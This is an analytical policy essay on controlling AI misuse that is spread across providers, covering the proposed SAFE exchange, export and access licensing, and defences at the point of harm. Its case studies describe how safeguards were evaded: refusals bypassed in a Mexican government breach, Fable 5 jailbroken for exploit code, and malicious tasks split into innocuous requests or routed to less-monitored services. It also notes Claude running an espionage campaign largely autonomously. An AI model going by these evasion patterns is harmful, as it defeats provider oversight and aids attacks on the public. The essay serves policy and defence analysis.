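A newer proposal, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), would pool information about failures of AI systems. Members of the Open Secure AI Alliance put it forward on 4 August 2026. The alliance has more than 120 members, including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). Companies that joined the exchange would have to disclose certain mishaps involving AI agents and keep detailed records of what went wrong. The draft includes deadlines, such as 72 hours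 for notifying customers, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) compares SAFE to NASA's confidential system for reporting on aviation safety. SAFE would collect incidents and near misses, tell affected organisations, look for recurring failures and publish advice on preventing them. Jacob Krell, of the security firm Suzu Labs, expects the near misses to be the most valuable part. He told Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, that when an agent tests a boundary and fails, the attempt never makes the news, although other companies running similar agents would benefit from knowing about it.

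The exchange could help with combined harms that nobody intended, such as the office agent that published its colleagues' home addresses. Its reviews would cover the model, tools, monitoring and suppliers involved, so investigators might see how two reasonable permissions led to a bad result. But a report would start with an incident or near miss that somebody had noticed. The proposal doesn't include comparing customers' activity across providers, so it wouldn't help find the fraudster with the fake shop.

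SAFE is also still a proposal. The Open Secure AI Alliance joined the Linux Foundation in September 2026, and that month its website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, still listed SAFE as a request for comments.

The US government has been planning its own exchange for longer. President Trump's AI Action Plan called on three federal bodies to establish an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, as Cybersecurity Dive reported. In February 2026 an official at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said talks were continuing and he knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). CISA had already published a playbook for voluntarily sharing information about security incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems (CISA, 2025).

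A separate federal group began work in July 2026, bringing together AI developers and companies that run essential services to share software vulnerabilities found by advanced AI and avoid duplicating work. Developers of open-source models also take part, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). The group could help a hospital fix its software before someone attacks it, but it doesn't combine the records of AI customers.

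*White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that in October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, critical infrastructure and civil society. According to *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (EconoTimes, 2026), members discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences at a meeting on 12 November. They also discussed standards for how developers report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information, but adopted no rule.

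In cybersecurity, at least, providers have an existing law to build on. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies exchange technical signs of an attack with each other and with the government, and protects them from some lawsuits when they do. It is due to expire on 11 December 2026.

In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) points out that biology has no established channel of this kind between government and industry. She argues for a centre where the two could compare information about how hostile actors try to use AI, including secret intelligence that companies don't normally see. This information could help providers judge a customer's purpose, which they can't tell from component counts. Pooling may also cause the fewest false alarms in biology, because few honest customers need the more unusual components.

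## The view that dangerous capabilities should be listed and licensed

People who favour listing also want to focus on rare components, but they would act before anyone has records to compare. A government, or the providers by agreement, would list the few components that a serious harm requires and that honest people rarely need. Anyone who wanted a listed component would need permission, and everything else would stay unrestricted.

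The best argument for this approach is that it can work without anyone seeing the whole combination. In Spera's example, the capabilities u1 and u2 together yield the forbidden capability f. If people can get u1 only with a licence, an unlicensed person who holds u2 still can't reach f. The company that supplied u2 doesn't need a join key, a shared database or any knowledge of its customer's intent.

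Most harms can be reached in more than one way, though. Suppose there are two routes to f:

- a, b and c together
- a, d and e together

Listing component a closes both routes. If someone discovers that combining b, d and g also yields f, the list must include at least one of those three. A list works only if it contains at least one component of every route, because an offender needs only one route that the list misses.

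### Three tests for a listable item

An item is worth listing if it meets three conditions. The harm must be impossible without something of that kind, the person must be unable to get the same result from an unlisted product, and a seller or host must know when the item changes hands and who receives it. The fake shop's payment page meets the first condition, but dozens of models and website builders can produce one, so listing it would achieve nothing.

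The capabilities usually proposed for listing are model weights, specialised biological design tools, models that can exploit software flaws, and certain agent functions, such as working unsupervised for long periods. A listing could require identity checks, logging, reports of suspicious use, or a licence that an authority may refuse. Only the licence can stop someone in advance, while the other measures make it easier to find out later who had the item and what they did with it.

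### Export lists for AI models

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model unobserved. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, whose developers do not release the weights publicly. The rule covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ computational operations, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's guide *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025). Companies headquartered in the United States or 18 allied jurisdictions could still send weights to most countries without a licence if the receiving facility met security standards.

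The rule included a substitution test that exempted published open weights and any closed model less powerful than the most powerful open one. The department used training computation as a rough measure of power, so releasing an open model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations would have exempted every closed model trained with fewer.

The amount of computation used to train a model is a poor guide to whether the model is necessary for a particular harm. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which Trump later revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold. Transfers of weights are also hard to observe, and a thief wouldn't apply for a licence as a company might. Gibson Dunn notes the department's concern that someone with a copy can send it anywhere in the world instantly.

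The rule was never tested because the Department of Commerce withdrew it two days before companies had to comply. In BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the department argued that the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries.

China proposed a list of its own on 16 October 2026. The draft adds 23 AI technologies to the country's export control catalogue, including some for models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It would ban exports of AI technology that generates and mutates malicious code, and restrict exports of technology that helps find software flaws, according to Xie and Huang's *Commerce Ministry Details Revision of Export Technology Catalogue* (2026), an article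 for the state news agency Xinhua. The commerce ministry said hostile groups could use such tools against critical infrastructure. The proposed ban also covers agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence and core government work, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). That item seems meant more to protect Chinese state systems than to prevent misuse.

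Because the Chinese draft names capabilities, it comes closer than the US rule to a list of dangerous components. However, it defines an export as the movement of restricted technology out of China. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad would count, but letting foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface would not. Someone abroad could therefore use a restricted Chinese model to look for software flaws without its developer needing an export licence. The US rule had a similar gap, since a customer who sends prompts to a hosted model never receives its weights. Controls on weights can keep a model off an offender's own computer, where no provider could monitor it, but they don't affect what people combine from hosted services.

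The draft also exempts technology that is already public, which makes sense under the substitution test. But Xie and Huang report that the draft would offer automatic licences to companies that release AI technology as open source. The first such release of a dangerous capability gives people a public substitute, which makes later controls on that capability pointless.

Until the catalogue is final, Announcement No. 48 (2026) from China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) requires exporters to register transfers of the listed technologies and state the recipient, destination, intended use and expected value. An exporter can lie about the intended use, but the authorities at least have a statement to check, which a count of components would not give them.

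### Vetted access to hosted models

Developers have also restricted access themselves, and their restrictions do cover use through a website or programming interface. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. Nolan (2026) reported that the company feared the model would make large-scale cyberattacks more likely. Anthropic started with roughly 50 partners and in June announced about 150 more, from over 15 countries, each of which had to meet security requirements before getting access. By then the first group had found more than 10,000 serious software flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

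OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders, Trusted Access for Cyber, admits individuals as well as organisations. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (OpenAI, 2026) describes plans to expand it to thousands of people and hundreds of teams. Members verify their identity, and those in the highest tiers can use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version that refuses less security work and can analyse a compiled program without its source code. OpenAI said when it started the programme that vetted users must still follow its usage policies. Applicants to a related scheme, Daybreak, also describe their professional use. OpenAI acknowledges in *Request Daybreak Access* that these measures won't prevent all misuse.

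Models that can exploit software flaws meet the three tests fairly well, at least for a while. They are probably necessary only for the hardest attacks, since the misuse that Anthropic recorded up to August 2026 mostly involved its less capable models. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to have substitutes of the same class within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they might release them without safeguards. Even a temporary restriction is useful if defenders fix their software in the meantime.

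These models do best on observation, because the provider runs the model and receives every request. But OpenAI warns that it may know less about the user and their purpose when a request comes through another company's platform, and it may limit access to its more permissive models there.

In June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a US government export control order barred all foreign nationals from using them, including the company's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could observe every request but had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The test of observation therefore has to cover whatever fact a licence depends on, whether that is nationality, profession or purpose. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company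 Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls for users' nationality.

The order also did badly on substitution. It followed a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes tests in which less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 (from the Chinese company Moonshot), found the same flaws. Every model tested, even the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it says the government's letter gave no specific details of the concern that might have countered the result.

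In late June, the government let more than 100 US companies and agencies use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). OpenAI was also asked to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others have also proposed a way to score jailbreaks. One of its four criteria is capability gain, which is low when people could do the same thing with weaker or widely available tools. A licensing authority could use a similar measure to decide which capabilities to list and when to remove them.

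Licensing would also require deciding who qualifies. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations will need the most advanced cyber capabilities, perhaps a thousand times as many as its first 200 partners. No company could vet that many by hand. OpenAI wants to automate the checks using objective criteria, and considers it neither practical nor appropriate to decide centrally who gets to defend themselves. But each new licence adds another account that someone could steal or misuse.

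### Identity checks for AI and cloud services

Some proposals would require identity checks well beyond cybersecurity. Egan and Heim (2023) recommended in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that companies renting out computing power for advanced AI verify their customers, as banks do. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify foreign customers and report those who train large models that could be used in cyberattacks.

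These checks could help providers pool their records, because a verified identity would be a much better way to match accounts across providers than an email address. They would also make bans harder to evade. They would be weak against resellers, such as the covert virology platform, because they would identify the reseller and not the person asking the questions.

Cloud companies know who rents a computer, but may not know which model the customer runs on it or what the model produces. A rule aimed at large training runs would also miss someone who rents a single machine to run an existing open-weight model.

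### Biological tools and agent functions

Biological design tools are models trained on data such as DNA or protein sequences. They can propose new sequences or predict what a change to a sequence will do. Pannu and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Use Capabilities of Concern of Biological AI Models*, argue that developers should test for dangerous capabilities before release, giving priority to those that could enable harm on the scale of a pandemic. A list of dangerous capabilities, rather than products, could cover a tool that nobody has built yet.

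The most dangerous of these abilities are better candidates for licensing than most because few honest users need them. Someone might need a design tool to create a new pathogen, but may not need one to reproduce a known pathogen. Timing affects whether people can switch to another tool and whether anyone can observe what they do. Research groups have published the weights of many biological models, and once a model is public, nobody can recall the copies or see who uses them. A licence could control a tool that its developer still hosts, but it would do little about one that people had already downloaded.

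Agent functions are harder to list. Claude carried out the espionage campaign largely by itself, but honest businesses want agents to do long unsupervised work, so requiring a licence for it would affect them too. A programmer can also build an agent by writing a short program that feeds each of a model's answers into the next request. If the program runs on the programmer's own computer, the provider sees only a series of requests. A specialised function such as GPT-5.4-Cyber's analysis of compiled programs is more suitable for licensing, because OpenAI trained the model for it and decides who may use it.

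### Listing access levels instead of models

The main objection to all these lists is that a general-purpose model has most of the component capabilities at once. A regulator can restrict one chemical without restricting others, although traffickers have responded by inventing designer precursors. But a single AI model can build a web page, translate a message, explain a laboratory technique and look for software flaws, so a licence for the whole model would burden everyone who uses it for something harmless.

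Supporters of listing can reply that a list could name a capability at a particular level of access, such as finding and exploiting software flaws with reduced safeguards, rather than a whole model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. When Fable's classifiers detect a potentially harmful cybersecurity request, they block it, and the less capable Opus 4.8 answers instead. Users without special access can still have Fable write a web page or translate a letter. OpenAI similarly argues that risk depends on the user and the level of access as well as on the model.

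This is a good reply for hosted models, but the lower access level is only as safe as the classifiers that guard it. On 2 June 2026 Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release of Mythos-level capabilities. A week later it released Fable 5 with classifiers that deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless. After the Amazon report it added a classifier that stops the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts routine coding more often. By the end of June nobody had found a jailbreak that opened up a wide range of harmful behaviour, though Anthropic thinks someone probably will. Open-weight models can't have access levels, because their users control the software around them.

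Splitting can also undermine the boundary between levels. Someone without a licence could try to rebuild a listed capability from requests that the lower level allows, much as Brown and colleagues' small model obtained dangerous biology answers from GPT-5 in parts. Anthropic could search for such requests in the Fable records it keeps to investigate jailbreaks. A catch-all control, which requires a licence even for an unlisted item when the seller knows or is told of a forbidden end use, might cover some of those requests, but only if the provider learned what they were for.

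## The view that controls belong where the harm is done

A provider rarely learns why a customer wants a harmless component. The companies that deal with the finished product, such as a bank, a mail service or a laboratory supplier, may have better evidence. People who would place controls at these companies accept that general-purpose AI models will sometimes help with harmful projects, and they focus on the step that would hurt someone.

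### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out this view in a 2024 essay, *AI safety is not a model property*. Their main example is phishing, in which a fraudulent message gets someone to open a harmful link or attachment. A phishing email might mention an urgent project deadline and ask the recipient to click on a link, as many honest emails do. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which is not shown to the model that writes the email. The only way to guarantee that a model never writes a phishing email would be to have it refuse to write any emails.

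They find the same pattern in other kinds of misuse. Someone planning a biological attack would mostly ask general biology questions. Someone spreading disinformation could ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. Better training can't solve this, because the user decides how much context the model gets. Developers may eventually fix jailbreaks, but no one needs a jailbreak to get a model to write a persuasive email.

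Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse should be outside the model, at the places where attackers use its output, which they call attack surfaces. For phishing, that means email scanners and lists of known malicious web addresses, which work whether a person or a model wrote the message. They developed the argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that recommends resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks. The defences it describes include email filtering, cybersecurity and procurement screening.

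One alternative is to give the model more information about the user so that it can judge intent. Narayanan and Kapoor object that this would put personal data at risk and break the security principle of least privilege, under which a program gets only the access it needs.

Narayanan and Kapoor make exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful however they are used, so models should refuse to make them. The two also think a blanket refusal is worthwhile for intimate images of adults. A model can't tell whether the subject has consented, but this refusal inconveniences honest users much less than a refusal to write emails would. They also consider account-level monitoring much easier than building safety into a model, since a reviewer can examine hundreds of requests and may know of an attack that has already happened. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied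 that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor's exceptions put them closer to this view than the two papers' titles suggest.

### Where the routes meet

Controls at the point of harm have a particular advantage against combined harms, because one control can cover many combinations of services. Suppose a fraudster can choose from ten models to write a web page, ten to translate a message and ten companies that sell mailing lists, which makes 1,000 possible combinations. Pooling works only if enough of the chosen providers take part, and a list of dangerous components must cover every route. But all 1,000 combinations end with a stranger's money going into an account the fraudster controls. A bank that stops the payment doesn't need a join key or any information about how the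 fraudster made the page.

It also doesn't matter whether some of the components came from an open-weight model on the fraudster's own computer. A policy paper on the website Educated Guesswork points out that skilled users can turn to open models when a hosted one refuses, and recommends concentrating on the downstream effects of misuse. In another essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that attempts to keep dangerous AI out of most people's hands are brittle because they depend on a single chokepoint, while resilience spreads defences across society.

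However, someone at the point of use has to be able to tell the harmful act from an ordinary one, and a payment to a fake shop looks much like a payment to a real one.

### Stopping the fake shop

Several companies handle the fraud after the AI providers have finished with it, and each of them can observe something the providers can't:

| Company | What it may observe | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
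| Mail service | One message going to thousands of people from a new address | Send it to spam |
| Browser maker | Reports about the shop's web address | Warn visitors |
| Payment company | A new shop with many orders and a growing number of refund requests | Hold the money |
| Fraudster's bank | Payments from strangers that leave the account at once | Freeze the account |

None of these defences has to be very good. If the mail service stopped 80% of the messages, a browser warning put off half of the remaining buyers and the payment company held half of the remaining payments, only 5% of the money would get through (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5). This calculation assumes the defences fail independently, which they often won't. For example, a web address with no history could get past both the mail filter and the browser's list.

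It is harder for the payment company to act in time. The clearest sign that the shop is fake is that nothing arrives, so if the shop promises delivery in three weeks, it may collect money for three weeks before anyone complains. The payment company could hold every new shop's money until customers confirm delivery, but many honest shopkeepers need that money to buy stock.

Banks can sometimes stop a fraud before the money has gone. Anthropic reported that a bank using its Mythos Preview model detected and prevented a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. The attacker had broken into a customer's email account and made spoof phone calls, but still needed the bank to send the money.

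A bank or payment company that identifies a fraud could also report it to the AI providers. The provider whose model wrote the page might be able to find the account responsible, and it would then know what the page was for.

### Finding flaws faster than people fix them

When the harm is a cyberattack, the software's maintainers are in a position like the bank's. Once they have fixed a flaw and users have installed the fix, it doesn't matter which models the attacker used to find or exploit the flaw. The main objection is that defenders may be too slow, because AI now finds flaws much faster than people fix them, and attackers can use AI too.

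Some of the best public evidence comes from Project Glasswing, Anthropic's vetted-access programme for Mythos. Anthropic also scans open-source software itself and publishes a ledger of the flaws it has reported or plans to report. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers in the ledger as of 2 November 2026, according to Poireault (2026), *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. By that count, maintainers had fixed about 4% of what Anthropic had reported. The number of fixes had risen by only 15 since early September, while the ledger had grown by 4,613 entries, according to Garrity's article for VulnCheck, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

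Anthropic's own figures are better, though still low. Its disclosure dashboard for the same date shows released fixes for 629 of 5,087 reported flaws, or about 12%. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German comparison of the two counts, explains that the higher figure includes every released fix, even if the maintainer never replied to Anthropic. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the dashboard showed 421 fixes in early September. The dashboard therefore added 208 fixes in the two months when the ledger added 15, which suggests that the ledger's labels are a poor measure of how fast maintainers work. More than half of the reports also appear to have gone out during those two months, so many maintainers had little time to respond.

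Some of the reports didn't need a fix. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 from Anthropic. Of the first 34, he rejected 19 as not security flaws, confirmed six as minor, and had yet to assess nine. Garrity found in September that Claude had rated 91.5% of flaws as critical or high in severity, while maintainers gave 51.3% of the same flaws those ratings.

Sorting the serious flaws from the rest requires human reviewers. By November, Claude models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws, and the outside firms that check them for Anthropic had reviewed 6,376. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes a service that scans projects for free. Maintainers can choose to receive findings before anyone has checked them, so they get the reports sooner but have to do the checking themselves.

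Software that connects AI agents to their tools can also be slow to get fixed. Researchers at the firm Alt Security found dozens of flaws in programs built around the Model Context Protocol, an open standard from Anthropic that lets AI assistants work with other computer systems. Developers had released fixes for the five flaws the researchers had made public, but many of those reported privately still had no fix, according to Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*.

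So far there is little sign that attackers are exploiting this backlog on a large scale. VulnCheck traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had used two of them. Garrity told the podcast Open Source Security (2026) in August that the number of exploited flaws was not growing from year to year, although the number recorded had risen sharply. This evidence is weaker for flaws that attackers find themselves and keep secret.

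Hurried fixes can also cause damage. In November 2026 outages hit Microsoft 365, United and Delta airlines and JPMorgan Chase, among others. Government officials ruled out hostile governments and criminal hackers, and efforts to patch flaws that AI had found appear to have caused the outages, according to James Lindsay's *Is AI Breaking the Internet?* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026). Lindsay thinks preventing worse attacks is well worth some delayed flights. He adds that by some measures ransomware and other destructive attacks have declined in recent months.

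Narayanan and Kapoor now take the problem of speed more seriously. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (September 2026), they call cyberattacks by AI an urgent risk, because agents can carry them out autonomously, and accept that more capable agents may upset the balance between attack and defence. They admit that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in cybersecurity and were too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions. They want those companies to be liable for what their agents do and to invest in controlling them. These measures give developers more responsibility than the 2024 essay did, but they mainly concern agents that escape a developer's control and would not help much with a customer who combines harmless answers from three companies.

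### Harms without a last checkpoint

Some harms, such as a misleading rumour passed on in private messages, never reach an organisation that could stop them. Social media companies can detect and label automated accounts, as Narayanan and Kapoor suggest, but a label won't help if real people pass the rumour on. The rumour may also contain no false statements. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research which found that true but misleading posts did far more than false ones to make people hesitate about vaccines, so a service that removed only falsehoods would miss most of the harm.

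Intimate images made without consent are another difficult case. A website can remove a picture after a complaint, but by then other people may have seen and copied it. Narayanan and Kapoor helped develop a method for judging how much an open model adds to existing risks. By that method, the added risk was substantial for these images and low for automated searches for software flaws. So the case for controls at the point of harm is weak for some of the harms that open models make worse.

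Controls on the materials for physical weapons may come too early to prevent harm. A supplier can refuse to ship a chemical, and a gene synthesis company can screen a DNA order, but neither can stop someone who already has the materials. If that person asks an AI model for help using them, the model's provider is the last company with a chance to notice.

Accidents are often easier to stop at the point where they would cause harm. The office agent that published employees' home addresses had to do so through the firm's website. The firm could set the website to hold any page containing a home address until a member of staff approves it, whichever tools the agent used beforehand.

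### Who bears the cost

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that defences at the point of harm "impose a great cost on the rest of society". Once anyone can generate a realistic video, for example, everyone has to find new ways to judge whether a video is genuine. They think AI developers, who profit from the beneficial uses, have a moral duty to bear some of these costs, but they see no legal way to make developers do so. As a first step, they suggest requiring anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. They also refer to the least cost avoider principle, which gives the duty to prevent a harm to whoever can do so most cheaply. For the fake shop, that is probably the payment company or the bank, while the shopper who loses money can do the least to prevent it.

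Large companies can often afford to defend themselves. Anthropic reported that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was fixing flaws several times faster than before. Lindsay warns that many smaller organisations and government agencies may lack the money, skills or incentive to keep up. Better access to AI helps only in part. Todd reported in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that experts still considered fixing flaws the bottleneck when Anthropic widened defenders' access to its models in October 2026.

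### The August 2026 open letter

Many of the companies involved say they want to help weaker defenders. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that on 27 August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 others warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. The list of signatories later grew to more than 150 and included major banks, TechInformed reported.

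The text of the letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, divides the work among four groups:

- Every organisation should treat cyber defence as an immediate priority and fix its most dangerous weaknesses first. If it can't patch a system without interrupting an essential service, it should protect the system in some other way and check that the protection works.
- Security companies should give operators of critical infrastructure practical help with AI tools and share what they learn about threats.
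- Governments should pay for defence where essential services lack staff or money, and speed up trusted access to capable models.
- Frontier AI companies should provide model access, training and "significant funding", especially to infrastructure operators with few resources. They should also make AI agents' identities traceable, which could help a bank or website establish whose agent it is dealing with.

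These measures would answer much of the objection about small organisations if the signatories carried them out. But the letter sets no deadline or penalty and doesn't say how much any signatory will contribute. A water utility with no security staff could cite the letter when asking for help, but signing it doesn't commit any company to provide that help. The letter also covers only cyberattacks, so it wouldn't help people who pay a fake shop.

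## Whether combined harms happen, and how much comes from unmonitored models

Which of these controls would help most depends on how offenders work. AI companies and security firms have published cases showing that people divide harmful projects among several models. In most of these cases, at least one company received something incriminating, which makes them easier to catch than the fake shop, where every request is routine. Much less is known about models that people run on their own computers.

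### Harmless code from a model that refused

In October 2025 OpenAI described a Russian-speaking malware developer who used several ChatGPT accounts. ChatGPT refused the openly malicious requests, so the developer mostly asked for pieces of code that weren't harmful in themselves and probably assembled them elsewhere. OpenAI puts such requests in a "gray zone", along with translating text and creating websites, because only the context shows whether they are part of an attack.

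OpenAI caught this developer without another AI provider's records. The developer worked on the same code across many conversations, using a small number of accounts, which left a history for investigators. The accounts also appeared to belong to people who posted evidence of their activities on a Telegram channel. Pooling records would have added little unless the developer was also getting code from another provider. OpenAI found no evidence that its models had given the group anything it couldn't have found in public sources, so the models probably helped mostly by saving time.

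Another group, which wrote in Korean, split its work more thoroughly, with each account keeping to one job, such as converting a browser extension or setting up a private network. OpenAI still recognised the accounts as a cluster, and many of them were active in the same narrow periods. Their activity overlapped with phishing attacks on South Korean diplomatic missions described in a report by the security firm Trellix. Another AI provider might not have been able to supply this evidence of the group's purpose.

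### One actor at several companies

Sometimes two AI companies find the same people independently. In 2025 Anthropic exposed an influence operation, a covert campaign to sway public opinion. OpenAI used Anthropic's public report to link the operation to an actor whose accounts OpenAI had shut down in 2024. If OpenAI had given Anthropic the actor's identifiers in 2024, Anthropic might have found the new accounts sooner, provided the actor had reused an email address or another identifier. This is a good argument for sharing information about known offenders, although influence operations may fall outside the Frontier Model Forum's agreement.

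A Russian operation called Stop News split the work of making a video between AI companies. Its operators had ChatGPT write a script, then cut the script into two-sentence pieces and asked ChatGPT for a video prompt to match each piece. They apparently gave those prompts to another company's model, which OpenAI couldn't identify. OpenAI therefore saw the political message, while the video company may have received only descriptions of short scenes.

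With pooling, the video company could have learned what the scenes were for, but that wouldn't have prevented much harm. The operation's main account on X had 172 followers. One of its YouTube channels had about 255,000 views across 50 videos, but OpenAI found no sign that other people had shared them or that the media had cited them.

OpenAI also banned a group that wrote phishing messages in several languages and asked ChatGPT how to automate more of the work with DeepSeek, a Chinese model. OpenAI couldn't tell whether the group did so. In at least one case, the email address used to register a ChatGPT account had reportedly also sent phishing messages, so matching email addresses can sometimes link an AI account to an attack.

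### Operations that went ahead after a refusal

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked in mid-October 2025 for help planning a covert campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister soon afterwards. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI found hashtags and cartoons online that matched the status report, but they didn't appear to come from its models.

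The user's other reports described a much larger programme, with at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on local computers. According to one, teams in the user's province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, both Chinese open-weight models. OpenAI couldn't confirm this. If they did, a pool of AI providers would have had no record of how those models were used.

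The social media companies were able to do more. The user reported that they removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within a few days. The posts that OpenAI found had hardly any audience. The most popular version of one video had four views, and the most popular cartoon on the art site Pixiv had 108. According to one update on the wider programme, fewer than 150 of more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, or about 0.3%, got over 300 shares or comments. The harassment of individual dissidents may have done more damage, since the user reported that some had become less active or given up entirely.

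It is hard to say how much AI added to an operation with hundreds of staff. A Russian case in the same report suggests that the accounts that post the text matter more than the text itself. The operators generated seven posts with one ChatGPT prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X. The most viewed post had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers.

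People with access to local models sometimes use monitored ones anyway. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups, probably in China, that used ChatGPT to write about American data centres and tariffs. They had to use VPNs, which hide a user's location, because OpenAI doesn't allow access from China. OpenAI couldn't explain why they preferred an American model. Some related accounts on X were posting text that OpenAI's models didn't appear to have written, so OpenAI saw only part of the activity. Neither group attracted much attention.

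### The breach of Mexican government systems

The best-documented attack involving two AI providers is a break-in at nine Mexican government agencies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026. Researchers recovered records of it from servers the attacker controlled. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) attributes the attack to one person, who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to break into the systems. The attacker had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 analyse the stolen data, then used the analysis to give Claude new tasks.

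Gambit Security, which investigated the breach, attributed it to a small group, according to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*. The stolen data included 195 million identities and tax records and 15.5 million vehicle records.

Anthropic received the more incriminating requests. Claude recognised the first ones as an attack and refused them, but the attacker got round the refusals. Schneier's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* quotes a press report that Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims and banned the accounts involved. OpenAI received large amounts of data to sort and summarise, a task that is probably harder to distinguish from ordinary office work.

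Pooling would therefore have been more useful to OpenAI than to Anthropic. Anthropic already had enough evidence to recognise the attack, and acting on it sooner would have done more good than seeing OpenAI's records. A warning from Anthropic could have helped OpenAI find the account doing the analysis. But the attacker might then have switched to an open-weight model for the analysis, since summarising documents doesn't require the best model.

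AI seems to have helped the attacker a great deal. The attacker wrote 1,088 prompts, and the AI carried out 5,317 commands in response, about five per prompt. Check Point Research considers the techniques familiar but likens what one operator achieved to the work of an advanced team. Nobody has tested how far the same person would have got with Claude alone, so we can't tell from this case how much the combination added.

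### Sending work to the service that watches least

EvilTokens, a phishing platform that criminals can pay to use, comes closer to a deliberate combination. Check Point Research reports that EvilTokens uses versions of Llama, Meta's open-weight model, to search victims' stolen email and write fraudulent payment requests, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to translate the stolen messages for operators who can't read them. Check Point thinks the platform's makers kept the riskiest writing away from OpenAI because OpenAI monitors more closely, and used its model for translation partly because translation looks innocent.

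But EvilTokens runs Llama through Groq, a company that hosts open-weight models, rather than on its own computers. Groq can therefore monitor its customers' requests, even though the model is open-weight. A pool that included Groq could have covered both parts of this operation, whereas one limited to developers of closed models would have covered only the translations.

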